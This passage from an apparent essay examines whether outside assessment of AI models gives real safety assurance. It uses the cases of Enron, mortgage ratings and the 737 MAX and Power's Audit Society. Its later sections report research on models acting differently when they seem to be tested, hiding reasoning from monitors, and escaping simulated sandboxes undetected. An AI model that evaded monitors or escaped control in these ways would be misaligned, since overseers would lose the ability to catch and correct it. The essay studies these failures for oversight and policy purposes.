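*Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) also gives evidence that people relax after someone else has checked. In the study, 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were right for three rounds, and then it missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five, and those following the robot found 3.3, so they missed slightly more than twice as many. Yet they still looked over nearly all of each board and rated their own effort as high.

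That matches the doubling in the example, but the person who relaxed was the one who checked last. An AI company usually tests its model before the assessor does, so the experiment is more relevant to assessors who start by reading a developer's reassuring results. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people who could see a colleague's marks searched for less time than the colleague had. When nobody could see anyone's marks, team members searched longer and found more than people working alone. An assessor might do better by running its own tests before looking at the company's results.

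The result without marks also suggests that a company could become more careful because an outsider will check its work. If the company in the example cut its misses to 20%, the risk would fall to 0.2% (2% × 0.2 × 0.5), half the risk that would remain if the assessor checked its work but the company's behaviour didn't change.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 20 would be unsafe. The company would catch 12 of them, and the assessor would flag 4 of the remaining 8. If the assessor also flagged 10% of the 980 safe models, it would raise 98 false alarms, and only 4 of its 102 warnings would be right. Executives who overrode half of these warnings could sincerely say that experience had taught them to. But unless they could tell which warnings were right, they would let two more unsafe models through.

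The example also treats every unsafe model as equally dangerous and assumes the company fixes or abandons every model whose faults it acknowledges. It assumes the three assessors make independent mistakes, but shopping among them wouldn't help the company if they all missed the same faults. It also holds the 2% fixed, although executives who felt protected might approve riskier models.

### Enron, mortgage ratings and the 737 MAX

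**Arthur Andersen and Enron.** Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it effectively controlled, and its auditor, Andersen, approved its accounts. In 1999 Andersen's lead partner on the audit told the board's audit committee that many of Enron's accounting practices were high-risk. A Senate investigation later found that no director objected or asked for a second opinion. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that advised on accounting standards, opposed some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in 2001 after Enron complained about him. Enron went bankrupt that December.

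Andersen was lenient partly because Enron paid it large fees, but the fees don't explain why Enron's directors ignored a warning that Andersen did give. The directors received a favourable audit opinion every year, which made the warning easy to overlook, and nobody required them to respond to it in writing.

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans and sold securities backed by the borrowers' payments. Rating agencies gave many of these securities their top grade, triple-A, largely because so many borrowers seemed unlikely to default at once. An investor might hold a security backed by five loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and lose money only if all five default. The chance of a loss is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵) if the defaults are independent, but 10% if one fall in house prices would ruin all five borrowers.

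House prices then fell across the United States. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The agencies used similar assumptions, so a rating from another agency added less assurance than it seemed to. Buyers also had less reason to investigate for themselves. Banking rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, whether or not the ratings were right.

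The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could block the Boeing 737 MAX, a power AI assessors lack over the systems they assess, but it let Boeing employees approve much of the aircraft's design on its behalf. A program called MCAS could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the program more powerful during development, and key FAA certification engineers later told investigators that they hadn't known about the change. In 2016, Boeing surveyed employees who did the FAA's work, and 39% of those who answered a question about undue pressure reported experiencing it.

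The FAA approved the 737 MAX based on an outdated understanding of its design. In October 2018 one crashed and killed 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, judged that this was enough for the time being, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

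These cases support all four mechanisms, but people remember them because they were disasters, so they show how assurance can fail and not how often it does. Commercial flying became very safe during decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers.

AI assurance also differs from the Enron and Boeing cases in several ways. An AI assessor's approval gives a developer less legal protection. Enron needed an audit to keep selling shares to the public, and Boeing needed a certificate to deliver the 737 MAX, but American law doesn't generally require a developer to get an outside report before releasing a model. Boeing employees approved the 737 MAX's design, whereas METR and Apollo Research don't work for the developers they assess.

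In other respects AI is the harder case. Andersen had detailed accounting rules to apply, so investigators could show where it had gone wrong. After an AI disaster, an assessor could argue, perhaps correctly, that no accepted method would have found the fault. Rating agencies had long records of defaults, although they used them badly, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX after two crashes, but an AI-enabled pandemic might leave nobody a chance to learn from the first failure. An AI model, unlike a mortgage, may also behave better because it is being assessed.

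### Power's *The Audit Society*

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* explains more generally how checking can reassure people without finding out much. Power, who teaches accounting at the London School of Economics, describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. Auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, which he attributes to political demands for accountability and control.

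Checking complicated work directly is expensive, so auditors tend to check the organisation's own system of controls. A hospital can then pass because it has a procedure for recording errors, regardless of how its patients fare. Power also argues that people rarely agree on what an audit should have caught. After a scandal, they call for more or better auditing and seldom ask whether auditing can do what they expect of it.

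A compliance review of a developer's safety framework could easily become this kind of audit, because checking that the safety team ran its tests on time is easier than checking that the tests measure danger. The industry's response to the Hugging Face incident also fits Power's pattern. The incident was a failure of supervision, and within two months the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had promised more outside evaluators.

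Power's thesis describes a tendency, though, and doesn't prove that every audit is a ritual. METR's tester at Anthropic attacked the monitors and found agents they didn't cover, which no review of procedures would have revealed. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. Power later returned to the criticisms of his book, and *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) points to a model of how auditing's effects persist, in which the audit trail shapes an organisation. At an AI company, engineers who know that an auditor will read their incident log may start to write entries for the auditor, so that the log would look more complete but be less informative to the company.

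### What the tests could establish in December 2026

Even an assessor with the right incentives can't yet establish some of what the public wants to know. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who appears to be talking to them. According to Krywko, its researchers changed only the user's apparent identity across the same tasks. When the user seemed to work for an AI company, models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do so visibly.

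An assessor might measure only how a model behaves when it thinks it is being assessed. Chiodo wants to sample models' behaviour when they don't think they are being watched. Steinhardt replies that samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. His objection matters most for catastrophic risk, because even a large sample of ordinary conversations won't show what a model would do with an opportunity that no customer has given it. An assessor can create that opportunity in a test, but the model may recognise the test.

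Monitoring was supposed to help with this, since a monitor watches a model during real work. On December 2, 2026, researchers at UK AISI published results from their pre-deployment tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. They note that one recent incident of agent misbehavior happened during the institute's own testing.

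The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. The harder the problems a model can solve without writing down its working, the more it could plan unseen by a monitor that reads its reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

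The institute also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its test runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45).

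The researchers had tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. An even newer model, which the institute calls DERWENT, scored 32%, so the trend isn't steadily upward. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The results don't show how often models try to escape in normal use, because the researchers had told these models to try.

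The decline means that an assessor's correct report can quickly go out of date. In the earlier example of a chain of safeguards, the company stopped 62% of subversion attempts, partly because the model wrote down its plans 90% of the time. If the next model wrote them down only half the time and nothing else changed, the company would stop about 34%. A developer that kept citing the report on the older model would be using it as cover, even though everything in it was true when the assessor wrote it.

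UK AISI acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Looking at AI evaluation more broadly, the lawyers Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) call current practice "strikingly thin" because it relies on fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests that reveal little about how systems perform in the real world. They want continuing evaluation with a legal basis, and argue that US law on government performance and purchasing already provides the authority for it.

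### Is a weak check better than none?

Defenders of evaluation accept most of these criticisms. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim concedes that test questions leak into training data, that developers aim for good scores on well-known tests, and that a score of 90% often has no clear meaning. He still thinks the results are informative, because comparing two models gives at least a rough idea of which is more capable. That can be enough to decide which model an assessor should examine for longer, but not to show that either is safe.

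Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, makes a similar reply to Sagan's argument about nuclear guards. He agrees that the harmful effects are real and cites some evidence that they occurred at American nuclear plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But he points out that they show only that managers should think carefully about the number of guards, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Cymek's 2024 experiments are better evidence for the defenders because they involved real people. In both experiments, teams found more of the targets than people working alone, even in the one where people relaxed after seeing a colleague's marks.

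One reader of Alfour's essay defended the assessors, arguing that critics should cite particular bad decisions rather than friendships. That is fair when an assessor has published enough for others to judge its decisions. But if the company has redacted the evidence, the assessor's connections may be among the few things outsiders can examine.

The numerical example mostly supports the defenders too. None of the problems in the table raises the risk above the original 0.8%, and an assessor whose warnings the company half ignores still removes a quarter of that risk. An outside check is worse than none only if the company relaxes drastically or several problems occur together.

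But the alternative to a weak check may be a stronger one. Suppose legislators would have required an assessment that cut the risk to 0.2%, but they drop the idea because a voluntary scheme seems to be working. If that scheme leaves the risk at 0.6%, it has tripled the public's risk. The defenders' reply also assumes that people know how weak the check is. A government that wrongly believes the risk is 0.4% may put off stockpiling vaccines or hardening hospital networks, which would have protected people from mistakes by any developer, including those no assessor has visited.
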